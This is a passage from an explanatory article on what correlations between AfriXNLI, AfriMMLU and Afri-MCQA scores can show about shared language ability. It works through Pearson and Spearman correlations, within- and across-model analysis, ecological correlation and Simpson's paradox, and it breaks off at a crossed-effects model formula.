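# What correlations between AfriXNLI, AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA scores can show about shared ability

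## The three benchmarks and the idea of a shared ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and report its accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly. No single benchmark covers everything a model might do, so most evaluations use several, and some of these may overlap. Researchers usually check for overlap by correlating the scores. If high scores on one benchmark tend to go with high scores on another, the two may be measuring the same ability.

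Three benchmarks for African languages can illustrate how far that reasoning goes. AfriXNLI tests inference between sentences, and AfriMMLU tests school and general knowledge. Both are part of *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), a collection covering 17 African languages. The third benchmark, Afri-MCQA, tests knowledge of local culture through questions about images. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also reports how scores on this benchmark correlate with scores on the other two.

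| Benchmark | Task | Options | Chance level | Test questions per language | Same questions in every language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | Judge how two sentences relate | 3 | 33.3% | 600 | Yes, in translation |
| AfriMMLU | Answer school and general-knowledge questions | 4 | 25% | 500 | Yes, in translation |
| Afri-MCQA | Answer questions about a local image | 4 | 25% | about 500 | No, each country has its own |

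Chance level is the accuracy one would expect from guessing.

### The translated benchmarks

Each AfriXNLI item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model labels the hypothesis as entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, or neutral if it does neither. For example, the hypothesis "I am certain as to the reason why" contradicts the premise "so I'm not really sure why". With the same premise, "I don't know why he transferred schools" is neutral, because the premise does not specify what the speaker is unsure about.

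AfriXNLI's items come from *Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference*, or XNLI, a dataset with 5,010 test items in 15 languages, including only two African ones, Arabic and Swahili. Adelani and colleagues selected 600 items for testing and 450 for development, in equal numbers from ten kinds of source, such as telephone conversations, fiction and travel writing. Professional translators then put the English text into 15 more African languages.

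The three labels are equally common, so a model that always gives the same label scores 33.3%, which is also the average score from random guessing. Some models do little better in the African languages. Tonja and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 81.1% in English but averaged 34.3% in the African languages.

The Lingala results are odder. AfroXLMR-76L, a specialised model whose training text included every language in IrokoBench, averaged 65.7% on AfriXNLI but got 33.3% in Lingala. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 32.7% there, yet it answered 61.0% of the AfriMMLU questions in Lingala correctly, which a model that could not read Lingala would be unlikely to do. Scrambled labels or mismatched sentence pairs in the Lingala file seem the likelier explanation. Afri-MCQA does not include Lingala, so the problem does not affect the 2026 correlations,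 but it is a reminder that a score can reflect a fault in the test.

AfriMMLU is based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large collection of exam-style questions that students in the United States gathered from free online sources. A typical elementary-mathematics question gives the expression 28 × 42 and four possible answers: 420, 816, 1,166 and 1,176. For the African version, Adelani and colleagues kept five subjects with 100 test questions each: elementary mathematics, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, international law and "global facts". They looked for subjects that seemed culturally neutral and that translators could handle. Many technical subjects were too difficult to translate because African schools teach them only in English or French.

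AfriMMLU covers several subjects, so its total score may not measure a single ability. In Twi, a language of Ghana, GPT-4o answered 68% of the mathematics questions correctly but 32% to 45% in each of the other four subjects, probably because an expression such as 28 × 42 needs no translation. A fifth of the AfriMMLU score may therefore depend little on how well a model reads the language.

Language coordinators recruited the translators for both benchmarks and corrected their work. Most translators started from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof started from French. Adelani and colleagues also ran an automatic quality check on the AfriXNLI translations. Most scores were between 0.7 and 1.0 for about 13 languages, but scores averaged around 0.5 for Lingala, Twi and Wolof. The checking model had not learned those three languages, so its low scores are weak evidence about the quality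 of the translations. Adelani and colleagues acknowledge "translationese", the slightly unnatural phrasing that translated text tends to have, as a limitation. However, translation also gives every language the same items. If a model does better in Hausa than in Twi, the cause may be the translations or the model, but not harder subject matter in the Twi questions.

### The benchmark with separate questions for each country

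Afri-MCQA gives up that guarantee in exchange for local content. Tonja and colleagues hired native speakers living in the countries concerned to take or find photographs and write up to three questions about each one. Each question was written in the local language and in English, with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Only writers whose trial batch of 50 questions passed review went on to write the remaining 450 or so for their language. Native-speaking coordinators then reviewed every submission. The 2026 paper covers 15 languages in 12 countries, with about 7,500 questions in all. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an account from the lead author's university, gives 16 languages and roughly 8,000 questions. Afri-MCQA also has spoken versions, but the comparison with AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU uses the written questions.

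One item in the Twi portion of the released *Afri-MCQA* data pairs a photograph of a soup with the question "What ingredient gives this soup its colour?" The correct answer is palm fruits, and the other options are tomatoes, red pepper and red oil. A model has to recognise the soup, read the question and know something about Ghanaian cooking to answer without guessing.

Not every item requires a model to read the African language, interpret the image and know the local culture. One question is about the sound made by an animal in a photograph, and the answer, "woof woof", requires no knowledge of Ghana. Another is about which university faculty occupies a building. Its four options (law, engineering, medicine, agriculture) are in English even in the Twi version, so a model with almost no Twi could still make an informed guess. The native-language score, meaning accuracy when the question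 is in the African language, therefore reflects a mix of these abilities that varies from item to item.

The proportions and the difficulty can also vary from country to country. When the questions were in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 87.9% of those from the Kikuyu set in Kenya but only 66.0% of those from Malawi. Since both sets of questions were asked in English, a weak grasp of Chichewa, the Malawian language in the set, cannot explain the gap. The Malawian writer may have set harder questions, or the model may have learned less about Malawi, but it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

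Ten languages appear in both IrokoBench and Afri-MCQA: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Twi, Yoruba and Zulu. A language-by-language comparison of the three benchmarks can use at most these ten.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The Pearson correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose there are n cases, and case i has the score $x_i$ on one benchmark and $y_i$ on the other. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two averages,

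$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator grows when a case is above average on both benchmarks or below average on both, and shrinks when the case is above average on one and below average on the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between -1 and 1.

The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. When no two cases tie, it reduces to

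$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case i.

GPT-4o's IrokoBench scores for five languages are enough to work both out by hand. Each case is one language, with x as its accuracy on AfriXNLI and y as its accuracy on AfriMMLU. The averages are 66.96 for x and 59.92 for y.

| Language | x | y | x minus average | y minus average | Product | Rank on x | Rank on y | d² |
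|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 75.2 | 67.2 | 8.24 | 7.28 | 59.99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 71.8 | 59.8 | 4.84 | -0.12 | -0.58 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Zulu | 67.5 | 68.2 | 0.54 | 8.28 | 4.47 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 64.5 | 61.2 | -2.46 | 1.28 | -3.15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Twi | 55.8 | 43.2 | -11.16 | -16.72 | 186.60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The products add up to 247.32. The squared deviations add up to 222.21 for x and 402.77 for y. So

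$$r = \frac{247.32}{\sqrt{222.21 \times 402.77}} = \frac{247.32}{299.17} \approx 0.83$$

For the ranks, the squared differences add up to 10, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times 24} = 0.50$$

The same ten scores give a Pearson's r that many readers would call strong and a ρ that they would call moderate. The two differ because of Twi, which scores far below the other languages on both benchmarks and contributes about three quarters of the numerator of r, but counts only as last place in ρ. Without Twi, r for the remaining four languages drops to 0.24 and ρ to exactly zero. Neither coefficient is the right one here. A single extreme case can sway r because r uses the sizes of the gaps, while ρ ignores the sizes and treats a one-point lead like a twenty-point lead.

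The overall level of the scores also doesn't affect either coefficient. If GPT-4o had scored ten points lower on AfriMMLU in every language, r and ρ would be the same. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate highly even when one benchmark is much harder than the other.

### Three claims that a correlation may seem to support

Someone who reports that two benchmarks correlate may have any of three things in mind:

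1. **Co-movement:** the two scores rise and fall together across the cases at hand.
2. **Prediction:** someone who knows one score can work out the other, to a useful accuracy, for a case not yet tested.
3. **Shared ability:** a single underlying ability produces both scores.

Co-movement describes scores that have already been collected, and r or ρ measures it directly. Prediction also requires the relationship to hold for scores outside that set. The straight line that best fits the five languages above is y = 1.113x - 14.6, where x is the AfriXNLI score and y is the AfriMMLU score. For Igbo, where GPT-4o scored 68.2% on AfriXNLI, the line gives 61.3% on AfriMMLU, about six points below the actual 67.2%. For Lingala, which has a problem in its test file, the line gives 21.8%, which is below chance level, while the actual figure was 61.0%. The correlation of 0.83 across the five languages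 did not prevent this error. Even when a prediction is accurate, it doesn't require an explanation of why the scores agree.

To say that two scores reflect a shared ability is to make a claim about what causes them. Psychologists call this kind of ability a construct, which can't be observed directly and is inferred from test scores. Here the obvious candidate is the model's general command of each language. But two scores can also move together because something outside the model's abilities affects both. Adelani and colleagues list how much text each language has in a large cleaned collection of web pages, with 630 megabytes for Hausa, 509 for Amharic, 257 for Zulu, 239 for Yoruba and 25 for Twi. GPT-4o's AfriXNLI scores in the worked example follow the same order. More Hausa text might teach a model Hausa grammar and, separately, more facts about geography. The two scores would then rise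 together without a single ability causing both. Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a correlation is only part of the evidence for it.

The distinction matters in practice because people use correlations between benchmarks to justify different decisions, one of which is dropping a redundant test. Translating 1,020 XNLI items cost Adelani and colleagues about $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria. That is modest for one language, but translation must be paid for again with each new language, and a benchmark like Afri-MCQA also needs writers, photographs and recordings. Someone who wants to skip a benchmark to save this money needs to be able to predict its scores from those of another benchmark, including for models that do not exist yet, but does not need to know whether one ability lies behind both.

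The other common use is to diagnose why a model fails. When a model gets the soup question wrong in Twi, the cause may be poor comprehension of Twi or a lack of knowledge about the soup. The first calls for more Twi text, the second for more material about Ghanaian life. To help separate the two causes, Tonja and colleagues ran AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU as controls, reasoning that both are easy tasks that depend mainly on understanding the language. Scores on the two controls often correlated strongly with each other but generally less strongly with Afri-MCQA scores, and they concluded that cultural and visual knowledge may matter alongside language.

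That argument concerns the causes of the scores, so it depends on the shared-ability claim. It also needs controls that measure little besides language ability. AfriXNLI comes reasonably close. AfriMMLU is a weaker choice because a model can understand a question about global facts and still not know the answer. Even in English, GPT-4o got a third of those questions wrong.

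## The correlations reported for Afri-MCQA

Tonja and colleagues compared the three benchmarks using five models from 2025. Four are small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3n 2B and 4B from Google, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B from Alibaba. The fifth is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offers only as a service. The number before each "B" refers to billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts, but it is not a full count. Gemma 3n 2B and 4B, for instance, have about 5 and 8 billion parameters, and their labels reflect how much memory they need.

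The prompts contained no worked examples. For Afri-MCQA they included the photograph, the question and the four options. They also included the name of the country, because accuracy was generally higher with it. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | AfriXNLI, English | AfriXNLI, native | AfriMMLU, English | AfriMMLU, native | Afri-MCQA, English | Afri-MCQA, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
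| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78.3 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 80.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 35.7 | 51.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 81.1 | 34.3 | 73.8 | 36.1 | 49.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 65.7 | 36.7 | 65.8 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 31.0 |

All five models did worse in the African languages than in English on every benchmark. Gemini lost the least, 2.4 points on Afri-MCQA, and Qwen 7B lost the most, 46.8 points on AfriXNLI. The Afri-MCQA averages cover all 15 languages, including five that the other two benchmarks lack. Restricting them to the ten shared languages changes each native-language average by less than a point.

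### The fifteen correlations

An average doesn't show which languages had low scores. To see whether the same languages were difficult on each benchmark, Tonja and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation between each pair of benchmarks for each model. The p-values in brackets give the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true correlation were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

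| Model | AfriXNLI with AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI with Afri-MCQA | AfriMMLU with Afri-MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | 0.684 (0.029) | 0.261 (0.498) | 0.373 (0.288) |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 0.880 (0.001) | 0.636 (0.065) | 0.463 (0.178) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.254 (0.479) | -0.388 (0.302) | 0.236 (0.511) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.426 (0.220) | 0.316 (0.407) | 0.479 (0.162) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.831 (0.003) | -0.248 (0.519) | -0.222 (0.537) |

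Each figure is a correlation within one model, with languages as the data points. The 0.684 in the first row means that Gemma 3n 2B tended to do well on AfriMMLU in the same languages in which it did well on AfriXNLI. It does not show whether models that are good at AfriXNLI are also good at AfriMMLU, which would take a separate calculation with models as the data points.

The two controls, AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, correlate significantly with each other for three of the five models. The exceptions are the two Qwen models, whose AfriXNLI scores in African languages are so close to chance that the order of the languages may be largely luck. None of the ten correlations with Afri-MCQA is significant, and three are negative. For every model except Qwen 7B, both correlations with Afri-MCQA are lower than the correlation between the controls. For Qwen 7B, AfriMMLU correlates slightly more strongly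 with Afri-MCQA than with AfriXNLI. The conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in July 2026, but these values come from the preprint.

### How many languages each correlation uses

The preprint does not give the sample size, n, which here is the number of languages behind each correlation. It can be worked out from ρ and p, because statistics software usually gets p by first converting ρ to a value called t:

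$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The software then calculates p, the probability that chance alone would produce a t at least that far from zero. Chance is less likely to produce a given ρ across more languages, so p falls as the number of languages, n, rises. Because the paper reports both ρ and p, n is the only unknown.

For Gemma 3n 2B, the correlation between AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU is 0.684. If n is 10, then t = 0.684 × √(8 / 0.532) ≈ 2.65, which gives p = 0.029, the published value. The same calculation for this model's other two correlations, with different values of n, gives these p-values:

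| Pair | ρ | p if n = 8 | p if n = 9 | p if n = 10 | p if n = 11 | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI with AfriMMLU | 0.684 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| AfriXNLI with Afri-MCQA | 0.261 | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.466 | 0.438 | 0.498 |
| AfriMMLU with Afri-MCQA | 0.373 | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.288 |

So two of the pairs use ten languages, and the pair of AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA uses nine. The p-values for the other four models are consistent with these sample sizes to within 0.001.

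All three benchmarks share ten languages, but the correlation between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA covers only nine. A missing score alone doesn't explain this, because a missing AfriXNLI score should also reduce the comparison with AfriMMLU to nine languages, and a missing Afri-MCQA score should do the same to the comparison between AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA. The counts would fit if AfriXNLI lacked a score for one of the ten languages and its comparison with AfriMMLU included a replacement from outside Afri-MCQA. The replacement could be Swahili, French or English, which Adelani and colleagues included in both AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU.

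The extra case could be English, but this is a guess. If it is, it would probably rank first on both controls and raise the correlation between them. For Gemma 3n 2B, removing a case that ranks first on both would lower ρ from 0.684 to about 0.57, which is not significant with nine languages.

### From weak correlations to cultural knowledge

Written out as premises, the argument that Tonja and colleagues drew from these correlations runs roughly as follows:

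1. Accuracy on AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU mainly reflects how well a model understands each language.
2. If that understanding also decided accuracy on Afri-MCQA, a model's best and worst languages would be much the same on all three benchmarks.
3. The languages on which a model does well on the controls match those on which it does well on Afri-MCQA only weakly.
4. So other factors, such as cultural and visual knowledge, may matter too.

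The Afri-MCQA paper concludes that limits in language understanding "may play a large role" and that cultural and visual knowledge "may be important as well". It describes the controls as only an "approximate measure" of a model's competence in a language.

The strong correlations between the controls for the Gemma models and Gemini fit the first premise. But a model can also fail a control because it handles the prompt badly. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) excluded three models specially trained in African languages, including Lugha-Llama, because they scored at or below chance even in English. Yet in *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of how to adapt open models to African languages, a version of Lugha-Llama scored 50.2% on AfriXNLI in English when the prompt included five worked examples. A low score without examples may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model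 knows a language.

The second premise is weaker, because each country has its own Afri-MCQA questions and some sets may be easier than others. The preprint doesn't list the control scores by language, so it is impossible to see which languages break the match for its five models. It does give Afri-MCQA scores by language for a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, and *AfriqueLLM* gives that model's AfriXNLI scores. Across the ten shared languages, the squared rank differences add up to 194, so

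$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 194}{10 \times 99} \approx -0.18$$

This is only a rough comparison, since the AfriXNLI scores come from prompts with five examples and possibly from a different version of the model. But it gives another weak correlation, and this time we can see which languages are responsible. Kinyarwanda, Sesotho and Twi account for 149 of the 194.

| Language | AfriXNLI | Rank of 10 | Afri-MCQA, native | Rank of 10 | Afri-MCQA, English | Rank of 10 |
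|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 39.7 | 9 | 57.1 | 1 | 68.0 | 2 |
| Sesotho | 44.8 | 3 | 37.4 | 10 | 74.5 | 1 |
| Twi | 36.3 | 10 | 45.1 | 4 | 63.0 | 4 |

Kinyarwanda and Twi rank much higher on Afri-MCQA than on AfriXNLI. Both also rank high when the questions are in English, so the Rwandan and Ghanaian questions may be easier for this model, or it may have learned more about those countries in training.

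Sesotho is harder to reconcile with the argument. It ranks third on AfriXNLI and last on Afri-MCQA, which by the reasoning above would suggest that Gemma 3 12B understands Sesotho fairly well but knows little about Lesotho. But the model answered 74.5% of the same questions correctly in English, its best English score across the ten language sets, so a lack of cultural knowledge cannot explain the low score in Sesotho. The wording of the Sesotho questions might explain it, or AfriXNLI might be a poor guide to how well the model reads such questions. Each of the five models in the correlation table got its highest English score on the Sesotho set, but scored at least 22 points lower when the questions were in Sesotho.

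Gemini's negative correlations raise a different problem because two of its Afri-MCQA scores are unstable. It scored between 75.8% and 82.6% in eight of the ten languages, but only 65.4% in Sesotho and 61.9% in Zulu. When Tonja and colleagues left the country out of the prompt, those two scores fell to 47.6% and 40.0%, while accuracy in each of the other 13 languages changed by less than three points. On the English version of the Zulu questions, leaving out the country raised accuracy from 67.4% to 88.8%. It is hard to see why a country name would help so much in Zulu and hurt so much in English, so there was probably a fault in how the researchers ran or scored these questions.

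Two doubtful scores out of ten can change a rank correlation substantially. Zulu ranks last of the ten languages for Gemini on Afri-MCQA. If it ranked first on AfriMMLU, as it did for GPT-4o among the five languages in the earlier worked example, the rank difference would be 9, and Zulu alone would lower ρ by 6 × 81 / 990 ≈ 0.49. Gemini shows the sharpest contrast in the correlation table, with 0.831 between the controls and negative values for both pairs with Afri-MCQA, but that contrast is too unreliable to support strong conclusions.

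### The evidence from English questions

Tonja and colleagues had a more direct way to separate language from knowledge, since every Afri-MCQA question also exists in English, with the same photograph and requiring the same knowledge. Gemma 3n 4B scored 13.7 points lower on average in the African languages than in English. But it missed 44.8% of the questions even in English, so most of its errors would remain if it read every African language as well as it reads English. The same holds for the other four models. Gemini, for example, missed 21.3% of the questions in English and 2.4 percentage points more in the African languages.

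This gives more direct support than the correlations do for the claim that something besides the African language matters. It doesn't show that the other factor is cultural knowledge, because a model may also fail to recognise what is in the photograph, or the question may be badly written.

On Afri-MCQA, the gap between each model's English and native-language scores is smaller than the share of questions it missed in English. Tonja and colleagues nonetheless suggest that language understanding is the dominant limitation, and MBZUAI repeats this in its account of the work. Their reason is that the gap is larger on the controls than on Afri-MCQA. But a large gap on AfriXNLI shows how much language matters for AfriXNLI, not for Afri-MCQA.

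The raw gaps are also hard to compare, because a model with a lower English score can lose fewer points before it reaches chance level. Qwen 7B lost 37.7 points on AfriMMLU and 18.5 on Afri-MCQA, but these were similar shares of its English accuracy above chance level, 77% and 75%. Qwen 3B also lost similar shares on the two benchmarks. For the Gemma models and Gemini, the loss on Afri-MCQA is still clearly smaller after this adjustment.

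Tonja and colleagues also compare the English scores alone. They write that the open-weight models did considerably better on AfriMMLU than on Afri-MCQA, which suggests general knowledge without much knowledge of Africa, and that the difference was smaller for Gemini. The averages only partly support this. Gemini scored 15.3 points higher on AfriMMLU, and only Qwen 7B had a larger difference, at 24.1 points. The difference was 15.1 points for Qwen 3B, 7.0 for Gemma 3n 4B and 2.1 for Gemma 3n 2B. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because nobody has matched the two sets of questions for difficulty.

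### Newer models

Models newer than these five do better in African languages. UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, runs Sahara, a leaderboard for a different collection of African-language tests. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scores 55.7 on Sahara, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 51.9.

Recent work on the controls has mostly used open-weight models. Grimbly kept ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, all with at most 32 billion parameters, and did not include Afri-MCQA. *AfriqueLLM* adds AfriXNLI scores for Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and versions of both that were trained further on African languages.

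These scores can't be added to the 2026 correlations as if they came from one experiment. Gemma 3 12B averages 42.4% on AfriXNLI across the ten shared languages in *AfriqueLLM*, while Tonja and colleagues report an average of 51.5% for the much smaller Gemma 3n 2B. Differences in prompting and model version can evidently outweigh a large difference in size. Finding out whether the pattern holds for current models would require running all three benchmarks on them in the same way and publishing the scores for each language.

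## Correlating over models and correlating over languages

Every correlation in the 2026 preprint compares a single model's scores across languages. The published averages also allow a correlation across models, in which the unit of analysis (what each data point represents) is the model instead of the language. An across-model correlation shows whether models that are better at one benchmark are also better at the other, which someone choosing a model for a service in several African languages needs to know. A within-model correlation shows whether a single model is better at the second benchmark in the languages where it is better at the first, and is the figure needed to decide which language most needs extra training text.

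### The five models as data points

Tonja and colleagues do not report across-model correlations, but their native-language averages are enough to calculate them. The first three columns of figures in the table below are new calculations from those averages. The last column gives the range of the five published within-model correlations.

| Pair | r, five models | ρ, five models | r without Gemini | Published within-model ρ |
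|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI with AfriMMLU | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.88 |
| AfriXNLI with Afri-MCQA | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | -0.39 to 0.64 |
| AfriMMLU with Afri-MCQA | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 | -0.22 to 0.48 |

All three pairs of benchmarks correlate strongly across models by Pearson's r, but the two pairs that involve Afri-MCQA correlate weakly or even negatively within models. The two controls, AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU, are the most strongly correlated pair within most models, which was the basis for the argument about cultural knowledge. Across models, they are the least correlated pair in all three columns. A researcher with only the averages might conclude that Afri-MCQA measures much the same thing as AfriXNLI.

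Five data points are very few, and one of them does most of the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.9 points above the average of the other four models on AfriXNLI and 47.4 points above it on AfriMMLU. When a fifth case lies at distances $D_x$ and $D_y$ from the average of four others, it adds $\tfrac{4}{5} D_x D_y$ to the numerator of r. Here that comes to about 1,247, while the other four models together contribute 18:

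$$r = \frac{18 + 1247}{1420} \approx 0.89$$

If the scores of the other four models had been uncorrelated, r would still have been 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.85 for AfriXNLI with Afri-MCQA and 0.96 for AfriMMLU with Afri-MCQA. A cluster of points and one distant point always lie close to some straight line, and the further away the distant point is, the less the arrangement of the cluster affects r.

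Gemini's scores belong in the analysis, at least at the level of averages. Gemini is much better than the four small models on every benchmark, and this gap is evidence about the benchmarks as well as about Gemini. But it is only one piece of evidence, and it gives little help in comparing two small models that are a few points apart.

The correlations without Gemini are no more trustworthy. On AfriMMLU the four remaining models all scored between 34.7% and 37.6%, so the values of 0.55 and 0.67 depend on differences of less than three points. The 0.99 between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA in effect rests on two points, one for each family of models. The two Gemma models scored about 51% on AfriXNLI and 40% to 41% on Afri-MCQA, while the two Qwen models scored 34% to 37% and 31%. Within the families, Gemma 3n 2B scored slightly higher than 4B on AfriXNLI and slightly lower on Afri-MCQA, and the same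 was true of Qwen 3B and 7B, so Spearman's ρ for the four models is only 0.6.

The Afri-MCQA averages also include five languages that the controls lack. Using only the ten shared languages for Afri-MCQA leaves both of its Pearson correlations at 0.97, because Gemini is still far ahead. The rank correlations are less stable, rising from 0.8 to 0.9 with AfriXNLI and falling from 0.9 to 0.7 with AfriMMLU.

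Most of that change comes from Gemma 3n 4B and 2B swapping ranks, because 4B loses its lead over 2B when Chichewa is left out. The preprint gives 4B exactly 53.18% in both Kinyarwanda and Chichewa, and somebody probably copied the Kinyarwanda figure into the Chichewa row. In Chichewa, 53.18% would be ten points higher than the model's accuracy on the same questions in English, and 18 points higher than its Chichewa score without the country name in the prompt.

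### Splitting the covariance

The two kinds of correlation are parts of one larger calculation. Suppose that every model has two scores in every language, and that someone puts all the pairs of scores into a single scatter plot. Let $x_{ml}$ and $y_{ml}$ be the scores of model m in language l, $\bar{x}_m$ and $\bar{y}_m$ that model's averages over L languages, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the averages over everything. The numerator of r then splits exactly in two:

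$$\sum_{m,l}(x_{ml}-\bar{x})(y_{ml}-\bar{y}) = L\sum_m(\bar{x}_m-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_m-\bar{y}) + \sum_{m,l}(x_{ml}-\bar{x}_m)(y_{ml}-\bar{y}_m)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the models' averages, and the second depends only on how each model's scores on individual languages differ from that model's average. The cross terms are zero because each model's deviations from its average add up to zero.

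Without control scores by language, nobody can do this for all three benchmarks. But the preprint gives Afri-MCQA scores by language for all five models, with the questions in English and in the native language. Here x is accuracy in English and y is accuracy in the native language. Using only the ten shared languages avoids the doubtful Chichewa score and gives 50 pairs of scores. The left-hand side is 9,089, of which 8,982 comes from differences between models and 107 from differences between languages within models.

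The correlation over all 50 pairs is 0.78. Over the five model averages it is 0.99, and within models it is 0.05. The overall figure is a weighted sum of the other two:

$$r = \sqrt{B_x B_y}\; r_{between} + \sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}\; r_{within}$$

$B_x$ and $B_y$ are the shares of the variation in each score that lie between models, 65% for English and 92% for the native languages. The weights are therefore 0.77 for the correlation between models and 0.17 for the correlation within models. Even a perfect correlation within models would add only 0.17 to the total, so the pooled correlation of 0.78 over the 50 pairs mostly reflects Gemini being better than the small models.

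The within-model correlation also depends heavily on one language, Sesotho, which has high English scores and low native-language ones. Leaving out Sesotho raises this correlation from 0.05 to 0.36, while the correlation between model averages stays at 0.99.

The split into between-group and within-group parts is only approximate for rank correlations. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, define a version of ρ for each part and show that the overall ρ is close to a weighted sum of the two. As with Pearson's r, the weights depend on how strongly each variable clusters by group.

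### When the two differ in sign

In the formula, neither correlation constrains the other, so they can have opposite signs. The total can then have either sign, depending on the weights.

Sociologists also faced this problem, because they often had figures for districts or states when they wanted to know about people. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 United States census to show that an ecological correlation, in which each data point is a group of people, can be much stronger than the correlation across individuals. Across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of people who could not read was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203.

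In Robinson's second example, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 across individuals but -0.619 across the nine divisions. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the country, yet divisions with many immigrants had low illiteracy overall. Someone who had only the regional percentages would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were less likely than others to be illiterate.

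Many different arrangements of individuals within groups give the same group percentages, and Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot validly substitute for individual ones. In the benchmark data, a model corresponds to a census division and its scores in separate languages to the residents. The five averages on AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA would be the same even if every model's best languages on one benchmark were its worst on the other.

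Robinson also found that the correlation depends on the size of the groups. It was 0.946 across the nine divisions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Merging small areas into large ones usually raises an ecological correlation, because averaging removes much of the variation inside each area. Averaging a model's scores over ten or fifteen languages likewise removes much of the variation among those scores.

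*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether a measure called the cosine gap predicts how well a model trained to find names in text in one African language does the same task in another. The cosine gap is how much closer the model's internal representation of a sentence is to that of its translation than to those of other sentences. Within each of the three models tested, language pairs with a larger gap tended to give better results, with ρ between 0.37 and 0.60. Pooling all 396 results from the three models reversed the correlation, giving a ρ of -0.18.

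Differences between the models caused the reversal. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap and the worst average results, while Serengeti had the smallest gap and the best results. Pooling the models mixed these differences with the relationship within each model. Idris and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups makes a trend disappear or reverse. They advise analysing each model separately, as Tonja and colleagues did.

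Correlations can also be computed over single answers grouped by language. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, asked four models the same exam questions in eight languages and had them write out their reasoning. They then changed one word of the reasoning to its opposite and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer dropped. On knowledge questions, confidence dropped more in languages where the models were less confident to begin with, and the correlation over the eight language averages was -0.97. Among answers within one language, the correlation was -0.01.

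Resck and colleagues see no contradiction in this. A cause that acts on a whole language, such as how much a model knows in it, should produce a pattern between languages but not between individual answers. The level at which a correlation appears is therefore a clue to the level at which its cause acts. Likewise, the 0.97 correlation between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA suggests a cause that differs from model to model, such as size or training. It is not evidence that a model answers cultural questions better in the languages it reads better.

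### Estimating both at once

Calculating a separate correlation for each model avoids Simpson's paradox, but it treats the five models as five unrelated studies. It also doesn't separate a language's general difficulty from its difficulty for one model. If Qwen scores low in Twi, for example, its scores alone don't show whether Twi is difficult for every model or for Qwen in particular.

A crossed-effects model is a statistical model that separates these influences. The effects are "crossed" because every language model meets every language, so neither grouping sits inside the other. For two or more benchmarks, a simple version is

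$$\text{score}_{bml} = \mu_b + u_{bm} + v_{bl} + w_{bml} + \varepsilon_{bml}$$

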